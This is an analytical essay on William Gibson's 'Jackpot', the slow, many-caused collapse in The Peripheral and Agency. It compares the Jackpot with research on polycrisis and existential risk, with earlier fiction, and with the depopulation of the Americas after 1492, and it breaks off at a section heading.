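# William Gibson's Jackpot as a model of slow civilizational collapse with many causes

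## What happens in the Jackpot and how Gibson describes it

The Jackpot is a catastrophe in two novels by William Gibson, *The Peripheral* (2014) and *Agency* (2020). It kills 80 per cent of humanity over about forty years. Climate change, crop failures, extinctions, failing antibiotics and a run of epidemics all contribute, and no single event causes it.

People use the name "Jackpot" outside the novels because it fits a kind of disaster that most stories about the end of the world leave out, in which a civilization fails slowly, from several causes at once, while people go on with their lives. In November 2016, days after the US presidential election, the blogger zandarvts (2016) wondered in *Last Call For The Jackpot Years* whether the real world was already in a jackpot, and left the question open. Some writers on catastrophic risk now use the word as shorthand for the same worry. They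 draw mostly on one conversation in the first novel, plus Gibson's later interviews.

### Flynne, Netherton and the stub

*The Peripheral* is set in a poor rural American town a few decades from now and in London some seventy years after that. Flynne Fisher lives in the town, where the main industry is making illegal drugs, and gets by on shifts at a 3D-printing shop. Her brother Burton, a Marine veteran with nerve damage from his service, moonlights as a security guard inside what he takes for a computer game. Flynne covers for him, and on her second night she watches a swarm of tiny robots kill a woman. The killing turns out to be real and to have happened in the future London. The man who hired Burton is Wilf Netherton, a publicist with a drinking problem.

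A quantum computer, rumoured to be in China, links the two periods, and Gibson leaves it almost unexplained. Only information can cross the link, but people in the future use it to rig lotteries and markets in the past, and to send back designs for devices that people there can print. Flynne can also visit London by remotely controlling a "peripheral", an artificial body. The first contact splits the past off into a stub, a branch with its own future, so nothing Flynne does can change Netherton's world.

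The Jackpot is history for Netherton but only a forecast for Flynne. In a passage that the science fiction writer Rudy Rucker quotes in notes on the novel, Netherton thinks about the other Flynne, the one in his own past, who either lived into the Jackpot or died in it like so many others.

By the end of the book Netherton's side is pouring money and designs into Flynne's world to steer it away from the Jackpot. Ainsley Lowbeer, a London police inspector who seems to know everything, directs the work. This is the novel's only attempt at rescue, and it is a secret programme run by people whom nobody in Flynne's world chose. Gibson disagreed with some reviewers who thought the ending was happy. In an interview with The Rumpus (2015), he called it the most unsettling ending he had written, because everyone in Flynne's world now lives in "a literal conspiracy theory", with Lowbeer scripting history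 from outside. He also said that Flynne's likeable town has the ingredients of fascism.

The klept rule London after the Jackpot. *William Gibson on the apocalypse* (Dunn, 2020) describes them as a loose, almost ungoverned oligarchy. Gibson got the idea in the early 2010s, when the novelist Nick Harkaway told him about the small firms that make life easier for London's real oligarchs and about City Hall's willingness to leave their money unexamined. Gibson told Dunn that the klept are "a sort of cartoon, but not an unrealistic cartoon, of late capitalism".

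### What Netherton tells Flynne

Netherton does not want to explain the Jackpot. In late October 2014, Gibson told the website io9, in Gizmodo's *William Gibson On the Apocalypse, America, and The Peripheral’s Ending*, that the character seemed oddly embarrassed about it, which Gibson accepted but could never put into words. Ploughshares' *Facing the Jackpot with William Gibson*, an essay on rereading the novel after the 2016 election, quotes Netherton's eventual explanation most fully. He tells Flynne that the Jackpot was "no one thing". It had many causes and no particular beginning or end, and it was "more a climate than an event". It was unlike the usual stories, in which a big event comes first and the survivors then run around with guns. No comet hit the Earth, and no war could quite be called a nuclear war.

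Netherton then lists what did happen. Droughts, water shortages and crop failures come first. Honeybees, nearly gone in Flynne's day, disappear. Other keystone species (those on which much of an ecosystem depends) collapse too, as does every top predator. Antibiotics, already weak, become even less effective. Diseases break out repeatedly, each outbreak big enough to be historic, though none is the single great pandemic. *How William Gibson created a post-climate apocalypse London* (Vincent, 2020) quotes the next line, in which Netherton says it all centred on people: what they were like, how many there were, and how they had changed things "just by being there".

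Netherton describes the other troubles as "tangled in" the changing climate, which suggests that warming made each of them worse. Drought clearly leads to crop failure, but he doesn't tell Flynne whether or how the loss of predators contributed to the epidemics, or which cause killed the most people. Gibson hasn't worked this out either, or at least hasn't published it. He told Dunn that he had never had the heart to draw up a full list of causes, for fear of depressing himself. Anyone who wants to use the Jackpot as a model has to supply most of the links between causes.

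The death toll is clearer, at 80 per cent of the population over forty years. At a steady rate of decline, the population would shrink by about 4 per cent a year after counting births (0.96^40 is roughly 0.2) and halve about every seventeen years. That is slow compared with a nuclear exchange, but extremely fast compared with anything else. The io9 interviewer made much the same point to Gibson, noting that Netherton calls the process slow, yet it was also quite quick. Flynne first asks what people did with all the bodies. Netherton tells her that they did the usual things, then for a while nothing, and that nanobots later dealt with them.

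Science sped up while people were dying, not in some later recovery. Researchers found cleaner and cheaper energy, better ways to take carbon out of the air, drugs that did what antibiotics used to do, and nanotechnology good enough to rebuild cities. Most people did not live to benefit. The survivors had a cleaner and more efficient world, and the rich among them owned more of it than before because fewer people were left to own anything. Netherton's London is rich, quiet and mostly empty, so the Jackpot doesn't throw humanity back into a dark age.

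Flynne takes the news calmly. The next day she tells a friend that the conversation either terrified her or was "sort of how I'd always figured things are". I'd guess most readers find this the best line in the exchange, because her town already has bad medicine, corrupt officials and hardly any honest work.

Nobody explains the name in this conversation. The blogger zandarvts reads it as "bitter irony", likening the collapse to a slot machine whose wheels all come up together, once in an epoch, and whose prize is mass death. This is the blogger's interpretation, not Gibson's, but it fits the end of Netherton's account, where a few people benefited from the collapse.

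### How Gibson came to the idea

Gibson developed the Jackpot while writing Netherton and Ash, a technician in the London chapters who mourns the extinct animals and has tattoos of them, rather than taking it from research on collapse. He told The Rumpus in November 2015 that he was only vaguely aware of any theory of a "slow apocalypse". The completed idea frightened him, and he waited "with actual dread" for the scene in which Flynne would hear it. He said much the same to Joshua Rothman for a New Yorker profile dated 9 December 2019 (Boing Boing, *William Gibson profiled in The New Yorker*, 2019). In the passage that Ploughshares quotes, Gibson recalls having to write the speech about the Jackpot very quickly, then looking at it and realising that he had never admitted this to himself before.

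In an undated video clip, which zandarvts transcribed in 2016, Gibson explains that he first imagined an apocalypse lasting 400 or 500 years. He cut it to forty because his plot needed Flynne on one side of the Jackpot and Netherton on the other, close enough in time to talk about the same world. The number is therefore not an estimate of how long such a collapse would take, and it doesn't support arguments that treat it as one.

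Gibson has since used other timescales. In February 2020 he told Dunn that if the Jackpot is going to happen, it is already happening and has been "for at least 100 years". He gave Vincent the example of plastic the same month. He could faintly remember a world with almost none of it, and his mother showing him a plastic letter opener as a novelty. He thought the plastic people had dumped in the sea during his lifetime would be doing serious harm there even without climate change. In The Quietus' *Missing The Jackpot* (2020), from an interview that same month, he joked that no street-corner prophet had ever carried a sign announcing the end of the world in 200 to 250 years.

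The forty years in the novel probably cover the deaths, while the century or more in the interviews includes the build-up of causes, which begins long before anyone would notice a catastrophe. Gibson doesn't make this distinction himself, so people can correctly cite him for either figure.

Gibson is franker about the recovery. He told Dunn that the nanotechnology was "a deliberately hand-wavy piece of sloppy sci-fi" that gave him a 22nd-century London to write about. In the same interview he said that faith in sudden technical rescue is most popular among the very wealthy. The causes of death in Netherton's account exaggerate trends that Gibson could see around him, so they deserve more trust than the inventions that save the remaining fifth, which are there because the plot needs survivors.

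The Jackpot is not a prediction. Gibson told Vincent that he had been prone to catastrophic thinking all his life, and that almost none of the disasters he feared had happened. This time he was bothered because the warnings came from other people, who knew far more science than he did.

### *Agency*, the television series and the missing third novel

In an October 2014 interview with io9, Gibson ruled out a sequel to *The Peripheral* because it would have to explain the quantum computer and who was doing what to whom, and would diminish the first book in retrospect. A year later, while writing a novel about present-day San Francisco, he told The Rumpus that he could no longer tell whether it took place in the real city or in a stub. He still opposed an overt sequel because it would let readers off the hook.

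Gibson was writing a novel set in 2017 and had assumed that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election. He told Michigan Public (2020) that he woke the morning after Donald Trump's victory to find his manuscript set in "a 2017 that no longer existed". He turned that 2017 into another stub, in which Clinton is president and Britain has voted to stay in the European Union, and the book became *Agency*. In it, Netherton and Lowbeer, now in 2136, try to prevent a nuclear war in the stub over the Syrian city of Qamishli, with help from an app tester called Verity and an AI called Eunice.

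*Agency* mainly adds the idea that better election results don't prevent the Jackpot. When someone asks Netherton whether people in the stub are happier than people were in his own past, he gathers that they aren't, particularly. Another character from the future remarks that the stub is at least still "a bit in advance of the pandemics". Gibson told Vincent that a world without Trump or Brexit would still be in deep trouble because of the climate and "the eight or ...".

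In the first novel, Netherton lists ecological and medical causes for the Jackpot, but by 2020 reviewers were adding political ones. The Tyee's *William Gibson Imagines Future* (2020) calls it a combined climate, pandemic and political disaster, and Vincent's summary lists democratic breakdown first.

Amazon's television version of *The Peripheral*, which ran for eight episodes from October to December 2022, changed the Jackpot a good deal more. In the fourth episode, Flynne learns that it began with blackouts across North America, followed by a pandemic, environmental failure and a population collapse, and later a nuclear explosion in North Carolina. This Jackpot has a first event and a sequence, both of which Netherton denies in the book. It also has culprits, since a later episode reveals that a research institute in the future has deliberately hastened the Jackpot in Flynne's timeline.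 Viewers who know only the series have seen a more conventional apocalypse. Amazon renewed the show in February 2023 but cancelled it that August, citing the Hollywood strikes, so these changes were never developed further. *The Best William Gibson Sci-Fi Adaptation You've Never Seen* (Dutta, 2026) was still recommending the series to newcomers in July 2026.

The third novel has not appeared. Gibson told Vincent in February 2020 that the series needed one, to fill in the century or so in which London changed beyond recognition and fell to the very rich. He was not looking forward to writing the worst part of the Jackpot. In December 2025 the blogger Zipp (2025), in *Random Notes on Agency by William Gibson*, estimated that another six-year gap would put the book in 2026, but Penguin Random House's *The Jackpot Trilogy Series* still lists only two titles. Flynne lives before the decades in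 which most of humanity dies and Netherton lives after them, so neither published novel tells the story of those decades.

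## What kind of catastrophe the Jackpot is

Gibson described the Jackpot loosely, so anyone who wants to compare it with real risks has to decide first what would count as one. Five conditions cover what Netherton tells Flynne:

1. Several causes contribute.
2. The causes make one another worse.
3. The disaster lasts for decades.
4. Nobody can agree on when it began.
5. Most people die, but some institutions and much technology survive.

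### Which conditions are essential

A slow disaster with a single cause, such as a crop disease that spread for forty years, would be familiar. People would name it, fund research against it and blame somebody for it. Gibson's Jackpot is closer to this than it first seems, because Netherton ties most of the other troubles to the changing climate. If warming explains nearly all the deaths, the Jackpot is a climate catastrophe with many symptoms. To be a collapse with many causes, it needs causes that are at least partly independent. Failing antibiotics qualify, since bacteria would evolve resistance even without warming.

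The death toll is very hard to reach without links between the causes. Gibson has spoken of eight or ten factors besides the climate. If ten unconnected causes each killed the same share of the people still alive, that share would have to be about 15 per cent to leave a fifth of humanity (0.85^10 is roughly 0.2). *Global Polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2023) cites a range of 10 to 25 per cent dead for a "catastrophic risk", so this would mean ten separate global catastrophes in forty years. But Netherton says that none of his causes was the big one. If each killed 2 per cent instead, 82 per cent of people would survive. Most of the deaths therefore have to come from interactions between the causes, which Gibson left out.

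The missing start date matters less. A historian in Netherton's London could date the Jackpot from the year of some great drought without changing anything about the deaths. The vagueness has practical effects, since governments usually want an event before they declare an emergency. But it follows from having many slow causes, so it adds little to the definition.

Mass death is clearly essential to this kind of catastrophe, since the same combination of causes without it would be only a bad century. Technology doesn't have to survive, although it does in Gibson's version because the plot depends on it. If London had also lost its laboratories and police, the outcome would have been worse, but the catastrophe would have been of the same type.

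### How slow it is

At the Jackpot's steady rate of decline, about 3.9 per cent a year, a population of 8 billion drops by about 315 million in the first year. In the last year it drops by about 66 million, because fewer than 1.7 billion people are left.

These figures are net of births. The United Nations estimates that about 130 million people are born each year and a little over 60 million die. For the population to shrink by 315 million in the first year with births at that level, some 445 million people would have to die, about seven times the present number. If nobody had children, the number of deaths would still have to be about five times the present one. With births at their present level, a town of 1,000 people would have roughly one funeral a week, compared with one every six or seven weeks at today's world average death rate.

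The yearly totals understate the danger towards the end. A loss of 66 million is close to the number of people who die now in an ordinary year, but it would come out of a population about a fifth of the size. Someone alive in year forty would be in as much danger as someone alive in year one, even though far fewer people would die that year.

Falling birth rates alone couldn't shrink the population this much. Roughly half the people alive today are under 31, so if births stopped tomorrow and death rates at each age stayed the same, more than half of the present population would still be alive in forty years.

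Netherton doesn't say how the losses were spread over time, and a constant percentage each year is only the simplest assumption. If the population fell by 160 million every year instead, the loss would grow from 2 per cent of the population in the first year to 9 per cent in the last. The series of historic epidemics he describes suggests terrible years separated by lulls, when people might well think the Jackpot was over.

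The fall has to take decades, but it need not take exactly forty years. If the same fall took five years, the population would shrink by 28 per cent a year, which nobody could mistake for normal life. Over the 400 years that Gibson first imagined, it would shrink by 0.4 per cent a year. Japan's population is already shrinking at about that rate, mostly because people there have few children.

The Jackpot is enormous and quick by the standards of catastrophe research. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) uses the death of 10 per cent of humanity as a rough marker for a global catastrophe. At a steady rate, the Jackpot passes that mark before the end of the third year.

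### Four research ideas that resemble it

Researchers have described parts of this type of catastrophe, but none of the four works compared here mentions Gibson. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite the researchers behind the other three, so the four ideas belong to one academic conversation. Its participants seem to have reached ideas similar to Gibson's independently of him.

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) comes closest to the Jackpot in spirit. It argues that researchers who study human extinction pay too much attention to spectacular causes, and it divides risk into three parts. A *hazard* is the outside danger, a *vulnerability* is a weakness in society that the hazard can act on, and *exposure* is the contact between the two. For an earthquake, these are the tremor, the weak buildings and the decision to build in an earthquake zone. If a society is weak and exposed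 enough, a minor hazard or a large number of small events that nobody notices at the time can start its destruction. The paper calls such endings "boring apocalypses".

The vulnerabilities Liu and colleagues describe include global reliance on a few staple crops and the public habit of laughing off disaster scenarios. They add that people knowingly accept exposure to danger for reasons other than survival. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans, which remains unsafe, and its people had reasons of history and identity to return. This fits Flynne's town, where people half know what is coming and carry on. The match is weaker on timing, because a boring apocalypse can end suddenly and the Jackpot doesn't. Liu and colleagues draw on Jared Diamond's account of slow, protracted collapses, but also on the historian Niall Ferguson, who thinks a civilization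 can look stable until a slight disturbance brings it down.

Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Manheim argues that ordinary technologies could also lead an advanced society to collapse, by making it fragile. New technologies rely on older ones, and firms prefer efficiency to spare capacity because they don't pay the full cost of a wider breakdown. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility grows until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

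If a system needs all of its N parts, and they fail independently with probabilities F₁ to F_N, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N). Twenty parts that each fail 1 per cent of the time make a system that fails about 18 per cent of the time. Manheim adds that this threatens civilization only if people have no simpler system to go back to, failures are rare enough for complexity to build up between them, and failures spread or happen together. A shared weak point can make them happen together. When the 2011 Japanese tsunami shut a single factory, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from it.

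The Jackpot mostly runs the other way, because the living world fails while technology keeps working and improves. Manheim actually treats ecosystems as the sturdier kind of system, since many species can do the same job and cover for one another. Gibson's extinctions strip that cover away. Manheim's hypothesis helps with the crop failures, because a modern farm depends on satellites, chips and remote servers, but it makes London's survival harder to explain. (The only Gibson in the paper is Garth A. Gibson, a computer scientist in the bibliography.)

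Lawrence and colleagues offer the most detailed account of how one cause could set off another. They define a global polycrisis as crises in several global systems that become causally entangled and significantly worsen humanity's prospects. They picture each system as a ball resting in a basin. Slow *stresses*, such as warming or growing inequality, make the basin shallower over years or decades, and then a fast *trigger*, such as a price spike, knocks the ball out. The system is in crisis until the ball settles in the old basin or a new one.

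Crises can spread between systems in three ways:

- **Common stresses** weaken several systems at once.
- **Domino effects** carry a crisis from one system to the next.
- **Feedbacks** send the damage back to where it began, so that each crisis keeps worsening the other.

*Polycrisis in the Anthropocene* (2024) adds that a polycrisis has no single underlying cause, which is very nearly Netherton's "no one thing". The Jackpot would qualify, but Lawrence and colleagues also count much milder troubles, such as the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008, and they think the world is in a polycrisis now. They define a crisis as sudden, so Netherton's epidemics fit that definition better than his slow extinctions do.

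Arnscheidt and colleagues connect this work to deaths on Gibson's scale. They keep hazards and vulnerabilities and add *amplification*, the process by which a hazard does far more damage than its direct impact. They illustrate it with a borrowed example of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. They also add *latent risk*, which present actions create but which stays dormant until conditions change. For example, if people cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, warming would return very quickly if some other disaster stopped the spraying.

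They admit that their framework still treats risk as a hazard that occurs with some probability. It therefore works poorly when hazards interact, trigger one another or develop slowly, and the Jackpot's hazards do all three.

### From a drought to an epidemic

The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) maps crises in two ways, as dominoes along a timeline and as loops. Both methods can map a chain from Netherton's list, from drought through crop failure to epidemics. The links in this chain are based on research and some guesswork.

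Warming is the slow stress, and a drought in a major grain region is the trigger. The food system is vulnerable because, as Arnscheidt and colleagues describe, it relies increasingly on a few grains from a few countries and companies. When prices rise, governments restrict exports to try to protect their own citizens, which usually amplifies the crisis by pushing prices up further.

The crisis then affects health. Hungry people resist infection less well, and those who leave home in search of food often end up crowded together. Warming also makes outbreaks of animal-borne viruses more likely, according to Lawrence and colleagues, so it strains food and medicine at the same time, and an epidemic can start before a famine does. Because antibiotics have become less effective, people then die of bacterial infections that doctors could once have cured. Liu and colleagues would presumably call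 this an active vulnerability, meaning one created by human carelessness. When farm workers fall ill or die, the next harvest is smaller, which makes the hunger worse.

This loop might not sustain itself for forty years. Lawrence and colleagues accept that one crisis can sometimes dampen another, and mass death would dampen several. Each year fewer people would need food, burn fuel or clear forest, and a sparser population would pass on fewer infections, so the disaster might ease after the first billion or two deaths. For deaths to reach 80 per cent of the population, the damage has to outlast the people who caused it. Some of it would, because much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, extinct pollinators don't come back, and a hospital that has lost its staff can't train new ones quickly. None of the four works calculates whether that would be enough, which is probably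 the biggest gap in the Jackpot as a model.

### Is it a collapse?

Netherton's London is the best argument that the Jackpot isn't a collapse. Collapse usually suggests a society that loses its cities, skills and government, but this London has better machines than ours, a working police force and plenty of money. It plainly hasn't gone through complete collapse in Manheim's sense, in which people lose the technology they depend on and can't go back to anything simpler.

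Arnscheidt and colleagues define global collapse differently, as a rapid change to a state in which the world system can no longer provide for the material subsistence of most humans. Four in five people die during the Jackpot, so it meets this definition unless forty years is too long to count as "rapid". By Netherton's day the world may no longer be in that state, since the system could be feeding most of those who are left.

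The second answer is better. The first is based on the place that came through the disaster best, and the novels show the later world mainly from there. The world system collapsed, and a smaller, richer one replaced it.

### Is it an existential catastrophe?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction, a collapse with no recovery and a dystopia with no end would all qualify. Bostrom's older definition, which Liu and colleagues quote, also depends on whether humanity's potential is lost "permanently". Under either definition, the number of deaths alone doesn't determine whether a catastrophe is existential.

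About 1.6 billion people survive the Jackpot, roughly as many as were alive in 1900, and they have clean energy and far better medicine. If their population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would return to 8 billion in about 160 years. On this view, the Jackpot is the worst thing that has ever happened, but it leaves humanity's long-term potential mostly intact.

The case for calling the Jackpot an existential catastrophe rests on the klept. Lawrence and colleagues warn that a crisis can end in a new state that is stable and harmful, perhaps with widespread poverty and political repression. They give slavery and imperialism as examples of systems that caused immense suffering because they were stable. If the klept can never be removed, Netherton's London could be an unending dystopia, even though it is comfortable for people like him. A police inspector who seems to know everything makes it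 easier to believe that they can't be removed. But Dunn describes the klept as loose and almost ungoverned, and rulers like that may fall out among themselves. A few decades in power are also very little evidence of permanence.

The Jackpot as written is a global catastrophe, but probably not an existential one. That answer depends heavily on the nanotechnology that rescues the survivors. Without it, they might face the trap that Arnscheidt and colleagues describe, in which a society that has lost its advanced technology can't industrialize again because its ancestors have burned most of the easily reached fossil fuel. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that survivors could at least salvage metal from ruined cities. Still, there would be a much stronger case for calling a Jackpot without nanotechnology an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.

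## Who cites the Jackpot and what they argue from it

Most of the people who cite the Jackpot are bloggers, essayists and reviewers, and few are academics. Futurists and researchers on existential risk would be its natural audience, but the term seems to appear only rarely in their published work. Literary scholars write about *The Peripheral*, but mainly as a novel. Bishop's *Ecological Recentering in William Gibson’s The Peripheral* (2022) examines how Gibson uses ecological time, especially the time of plants. Suoranta's *The Ironic Transhumanity of William Gibson’s The Peripheral* discusses the characters as metaphorical cyborgs.

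### Farrell on who survives

The political scientist Henry Farrell has made the most use of the idea. His essay *The Peripheral* (2015), which shares the novel's title, treats the Jackpot as a rigged game in which people who were already rich and well connected mostly survived and most others disappeared. He thinks Gibson turned the gap between the richest 1 per cent and everyone else into a law of physics, since the two groups can never touch. In his reading, people in Flynne's world can hope only for kind masters, and he compares Lowbeer's friends at their best to a Western aid organisation in Somalia, which upsets local power simply by being there.

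This changes the meaning of the name. In the slot-machine reading, everybody loses by bad luck, whereas Farrell's casino has owners. History also supports his view of who dies. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people often starve because they can't afford food, even when there is enough of it nearby.

Farrell (2020), in *Agency*, drew a longer argument from the second novel in April 2020, a few weeks into the pandemic. He thought it implied that human activity and the natural world were damaging each other in feedback loops, and that democracies and international bodies couldn't slow these loops and would probably break under the strain. On this reading, the best remaining hope would be a mild autocracy devoted to survival, though a ruthless and unstable oligarchy was more likely. He didn't know whether Gibson believed any of this.

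Farrell also supplies a cause that Gibson left vague. Rich people once had a reason to want honest courts at home, which protected their fortunes from the state and benefited everybody else too. An oligarch who can move his money to London no longer needs those courts, or any bargain with poorer people. If Farrell is right, the countries with the most corrupt elites will be the least able to respond when harvests fail.

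He doubts the klept will last. He likens Lowbeer to the *podestà*, an official whom the feuding clans of Genoa allowed to keep the peace so long as he did nothing more. Lowbeer is very old and has no obvious successor, and in Genoa the clans went back to war. The comparison weakens the case for calling Netherton's London a permanent dystopia.

Farrell rejects parts of the argument he finds in Gibson's work. *Agency* suggests that Russian manipulation of social media produced Brexit and Trump's victory, but Farrell notes that most political scientists think the Russian effort changed little. He also cites a survey of research which found that expensive campaigns have no measurable effect on whom voters prefer. He allows that much more general AI might be better at manipulating people but doesn't expect it soon, a prediction that has not held up well.

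He has also changed his mind about the two books. In 2020 he called *Agency* the more pessimistic one. When he republished the 2015 essay in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, as *The Peripheral*, he called *Agency* greatly inferior. He now sees it as a product of the short period when many people believed that Clinton would obviously have won without social media manipulation, and he thinks this diluted the "bleak realism" of the first novel. His preference for *The Peripheral* makes sense if the Jackpot has many causes, since a story about one stolen election gives readers a single culprit and suggests that the damage could be undone.

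### Potter, Mason and looser uses

Andrew Potter, a Canadian journalist and professor of public policy, based a book on the idea. COVID-19 led him to wonder whether the end might be a long series of smaller events, according to 49th Shelf's *On Decline*. In *Déclin*, the French edition, Potter (2022) titles his introduction "Welcome to the Jackpot" and presents the book as an attempt to explain what Gibson meant. He defines decline as a run of shocks and recoveries in which each shock is slightly worse than the last and each recovery slightly less durable. He argues that this happens mainly because modern societies have reached the limits of reason and of their ability to solve problems.

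Potter's causes include antibiotic resistance and vanishing insects, which are in Netherton's account, but also slow economic growth, political division and nostalgia. A country could suffer the last three without anyone dying early, so his version lacks the mass death that makes the Jackpot a catastrophe. Potter observes that the world has had a serious disruption about every ten years since 1968, which a pessimist can take as proof of fragility and an optimist as proof of strength. Settling the question would require measuring whether the recoveries are getting weaker.

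In *The Jackpot Explained*, Meyers (2022) treats the Jackpot as the moment when the English economist Thomas Malthus's warning that population would outgrow food finally comes true. Potter instead counts falling birth rates among the symptoms of decline, so the Jackpot has been used to warn about both overpopulation and underpopulation.

The closest link to research is a short blog note by the programmer Justin Mason. In *Climate endgame*, posted on jmason.ie in 2022, he quoted a news report about a paper on extreme climate risk and remarked that Gibson's Jackpot "would like a word". In that paper, also titled *Climate Endgame*, Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes of warming and called for studies of how risks spread and amplify one another. In the example Mason quotes, a cyclone knocks out the electricity supply and a heatwave then kills people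 who can't cool their homes.

Kemp and colleagues named famine, extreme weather, conflict and insect-borne disease as the main ways warming could kill on a huge scale. Most of that list overlaps with Netherton's account of the Jackpot. But their paper starts from climate change, so it leaves open whether troubles with separate origins, such as antibiotic resistance, could together do as much harm.

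Other writers use "Jackpot" more loosely. In *The Jackpot*, From78 keeps a running collection of news that seems like it might be part of a jackpot, including an index of authoritarian government. Cotton Mouth, in *The Jackpot* (2026), adds extreme individualism and imagines AI making every song and film for an audience of one until people have no shared culture left. Some of this may turn out to matter, but the idea can't be tested if almost any bad news counts as evidence for it.

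### Gibson's own argument

Gibson makes a more limited claim, which he put most compactly to The Quietus in February 2020. No culture, he said, has ever had a myth of an apocalypse with many causes and a long duration. If we are facing an apocalypse, it is of that sort, and this may be why people find it so hard to grasp what is happening. The argument has three premises:

1. People picture the apocalypse as one sudden event.
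2. The apocalypse they most plausibly face is slow and has many causes.
3. People fail to respond to dangers that don't fit their picture.

Gibson applied the idea to COVID-19 in an exchange with the actor Wendell Pierce, reproduced in Miskatonic University Press' *Jackpot*. Pierce asked whether the pandemic was an extinction event. Gibson replied "potentially", but said that any such event would be far more incremental than people imagine, and that humans had in a sense caused the pandemic very gradually.

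### Sudden and slow endings

Popular films mostly support Gibson's view that people picture the end as a single sudden event. Potter describes the standard opening, in which the hero makes breakfast while the television news mentions odd weather and a threatening dictator, and then one enormous event gets everyone's attention. Gibson's stock example in his interview with Gizmodo was John Wyndham's triffids, the walking poisonous plants that fill the streets one morning. He said nobody tells a story about waking to find the ozone layer "slightly more tatty" than the night before. The television version of *The Peripheral* also supports his view, because its writers gave the Jackpot a first event.

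The claim that no culture has imagined a slow ending is wrong. Hindu tradition places the present in the Kali Yuga, an age of moral and physical decline that lasts hundreds of thousands of years. Many Japanese Buddhists believed that a long final age of decay began in 1052.

Modern novelists also described this kind of collapse before Gibson. In John Brunner's *The Sheep Look Up* (1972), pollution, crop pests, contaminated food and drug-resistant disease combine to destroy the United States. The main action takes only a year, but the causes have been building for decades. Octavia Butler's version is even closer to Gibson's. *Parable of the Sower* (1993) follows a teenager through a California that is falling apart from drought, poverty and violence, with no single disaster to blame. In the sequel, *Parable of the Talents* (1998), a character recalls that journalists dated the collapse, bitterly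 nicknamed "the Pox", from 2015 to 2030. He thinks it began much earlier and hasn't ended, and he blames people's refusal to deal with obvious problems. The Pox shares the Jackpot's many causes, disputed beginning and sour name, and Butler wrote about it sixteen years before Gibson's Netherton described the Jackpot.

In *La littérature contemporaine devant le mythe de l'effondrement*, Engélibert criticises a "myth of collapse" in which the end is global, sudden and final. He treats several French novels, some of which depict slow degradation, as an antidote to this myth.

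In 1972, *The Limits to Growth*, which sold millions of copies, presented an influential forecast of slow collapse with many causes. Donella Meadows and colleagues built a computer model in which population, industry, food, resources and pollution affected one another. In its standard run, growth continued into the twenty-first century, and then population and industrial output went into a long decline. Yet the book's summary warned of a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline", so the idea of a sudden end appeals strongly even to people whose model runs to 2100.

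Readers commenting on Farrell's 2015 essay pointed to an earlier use of the name in Robert Heinlein's story "The Year of the Jackpot" (1952), in which a statistician notices that many unrelated cycles are about to reach their worst points together. Heinlein begins with many causes but then has the sun explode. Gibson is right that most stories of collapse rely on a single cause, but stories with many causes did exist before his.

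### The Americas after 1492

Gibson's claim about which apocalypse is most plausible is harder to test, because nothing like the Jackpot has happened to the whole world. The closest precedent is the collapse of the Indigenous population of the Americas. In 2019 Alexander Koch and colleagues combined regional estimates to put that population at about 60 million in 1492 and about 6 million in 1600, a loss of 90 per cent, or about 2.1 per cent a year. At that rate, losing 80 per cent takes about 75 years, nearly twice as long as in the Jackpot.

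These figures are uncertain. Twentieth-century estimates of the population in 1492 ranged from about 8 million to more than 100 million, and the middle half of Koch's range runs from about 45 to 78 million. A 2011 study of mitochondrial DNA by Brendan O'Fallon and Lars Fehren-Schmitz found a temporary fall of only about half, but their method measures the breeding population of women, which doesn't have to shrink in proportion to the total population. Few historians doubt that the losses in the worst-hit regions were enormous.

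Repeated waves of smallpox, measles and other infections to which people had no immunity caused a large share of the deaths, but other causes contributed. Andrés Reséndez argues in *The Other Slavery* (2016) that forced labour and hunger had already destroyed most of Hispaniola's population before smallpox reached the island in 1518. In Mexico, the epidemics of 1545 and 1576 struck during a long drought that Rodolfo Acuña-Soto and colleagues traced in tree rings. Åshild Vågene and colleagues later found a *Salmonella* bacterium in the teeth of people buried during the 1545 epidemic. Spanish officials were also moving scattered villagers into crowded towns. Drought, hunger, crowding and infection combined there much as they do in Netherton's account.

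The depopulation of the Americas shows that a catastrophe with several causes can kill most people on two continents over a few generations. Unlike the Jackpot, it involved an invasion with a known date, without which the main diseases would not have arrived when they did. Conquerors from outside also took the land and silver, while in Gibson's version the civilization causes the damage it suffers. And most of humanity lived elsewhere and carried on. The precedent doesn't show that losses on this scale are likely.

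The main objection to the idea of a slow catastrophe is that people have time to adapt. Malthus published his warning in 1798, when the world had about a billion people. It now has more than eight billion, because farmers found new land, fertilisers and better seeds. By Gibson's account in the New Statesman, any Jackpot was already under way during the past century, yet in that time the population quadrupled and average life expectancy roughly doubled. The causes may have been building up throughout, but if so, these gains are not evidence for or against his account.

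Indigenous Americans had a century to adapt but couldn't. The demographer Massimo Livi Bacci argues that populations can usually recover from epidemics, as Europe eventually did after the Black Death, but that colonial rule broke up families and took away the labour and land that recovery needed. Time to adapt helps mainly people who control their own resources, as Farrell also argues about the Jackpot. This suggests that a slow catastrophe might kill a great many poor people while richer people adapt fairly well. The death toll would be terrible, but not necessarily close to the Jackpot's 80 per cent.

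Sudden dangers also remain plausible, so the case that a slow apocalypse is the most plausible kind is unproven. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. These are one philosopher's judgements, and they don't count a Jackpot that humanity recovers from, but they rank the dangers in roughly the opposite order from Gibson.

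### Slow dangers and public response

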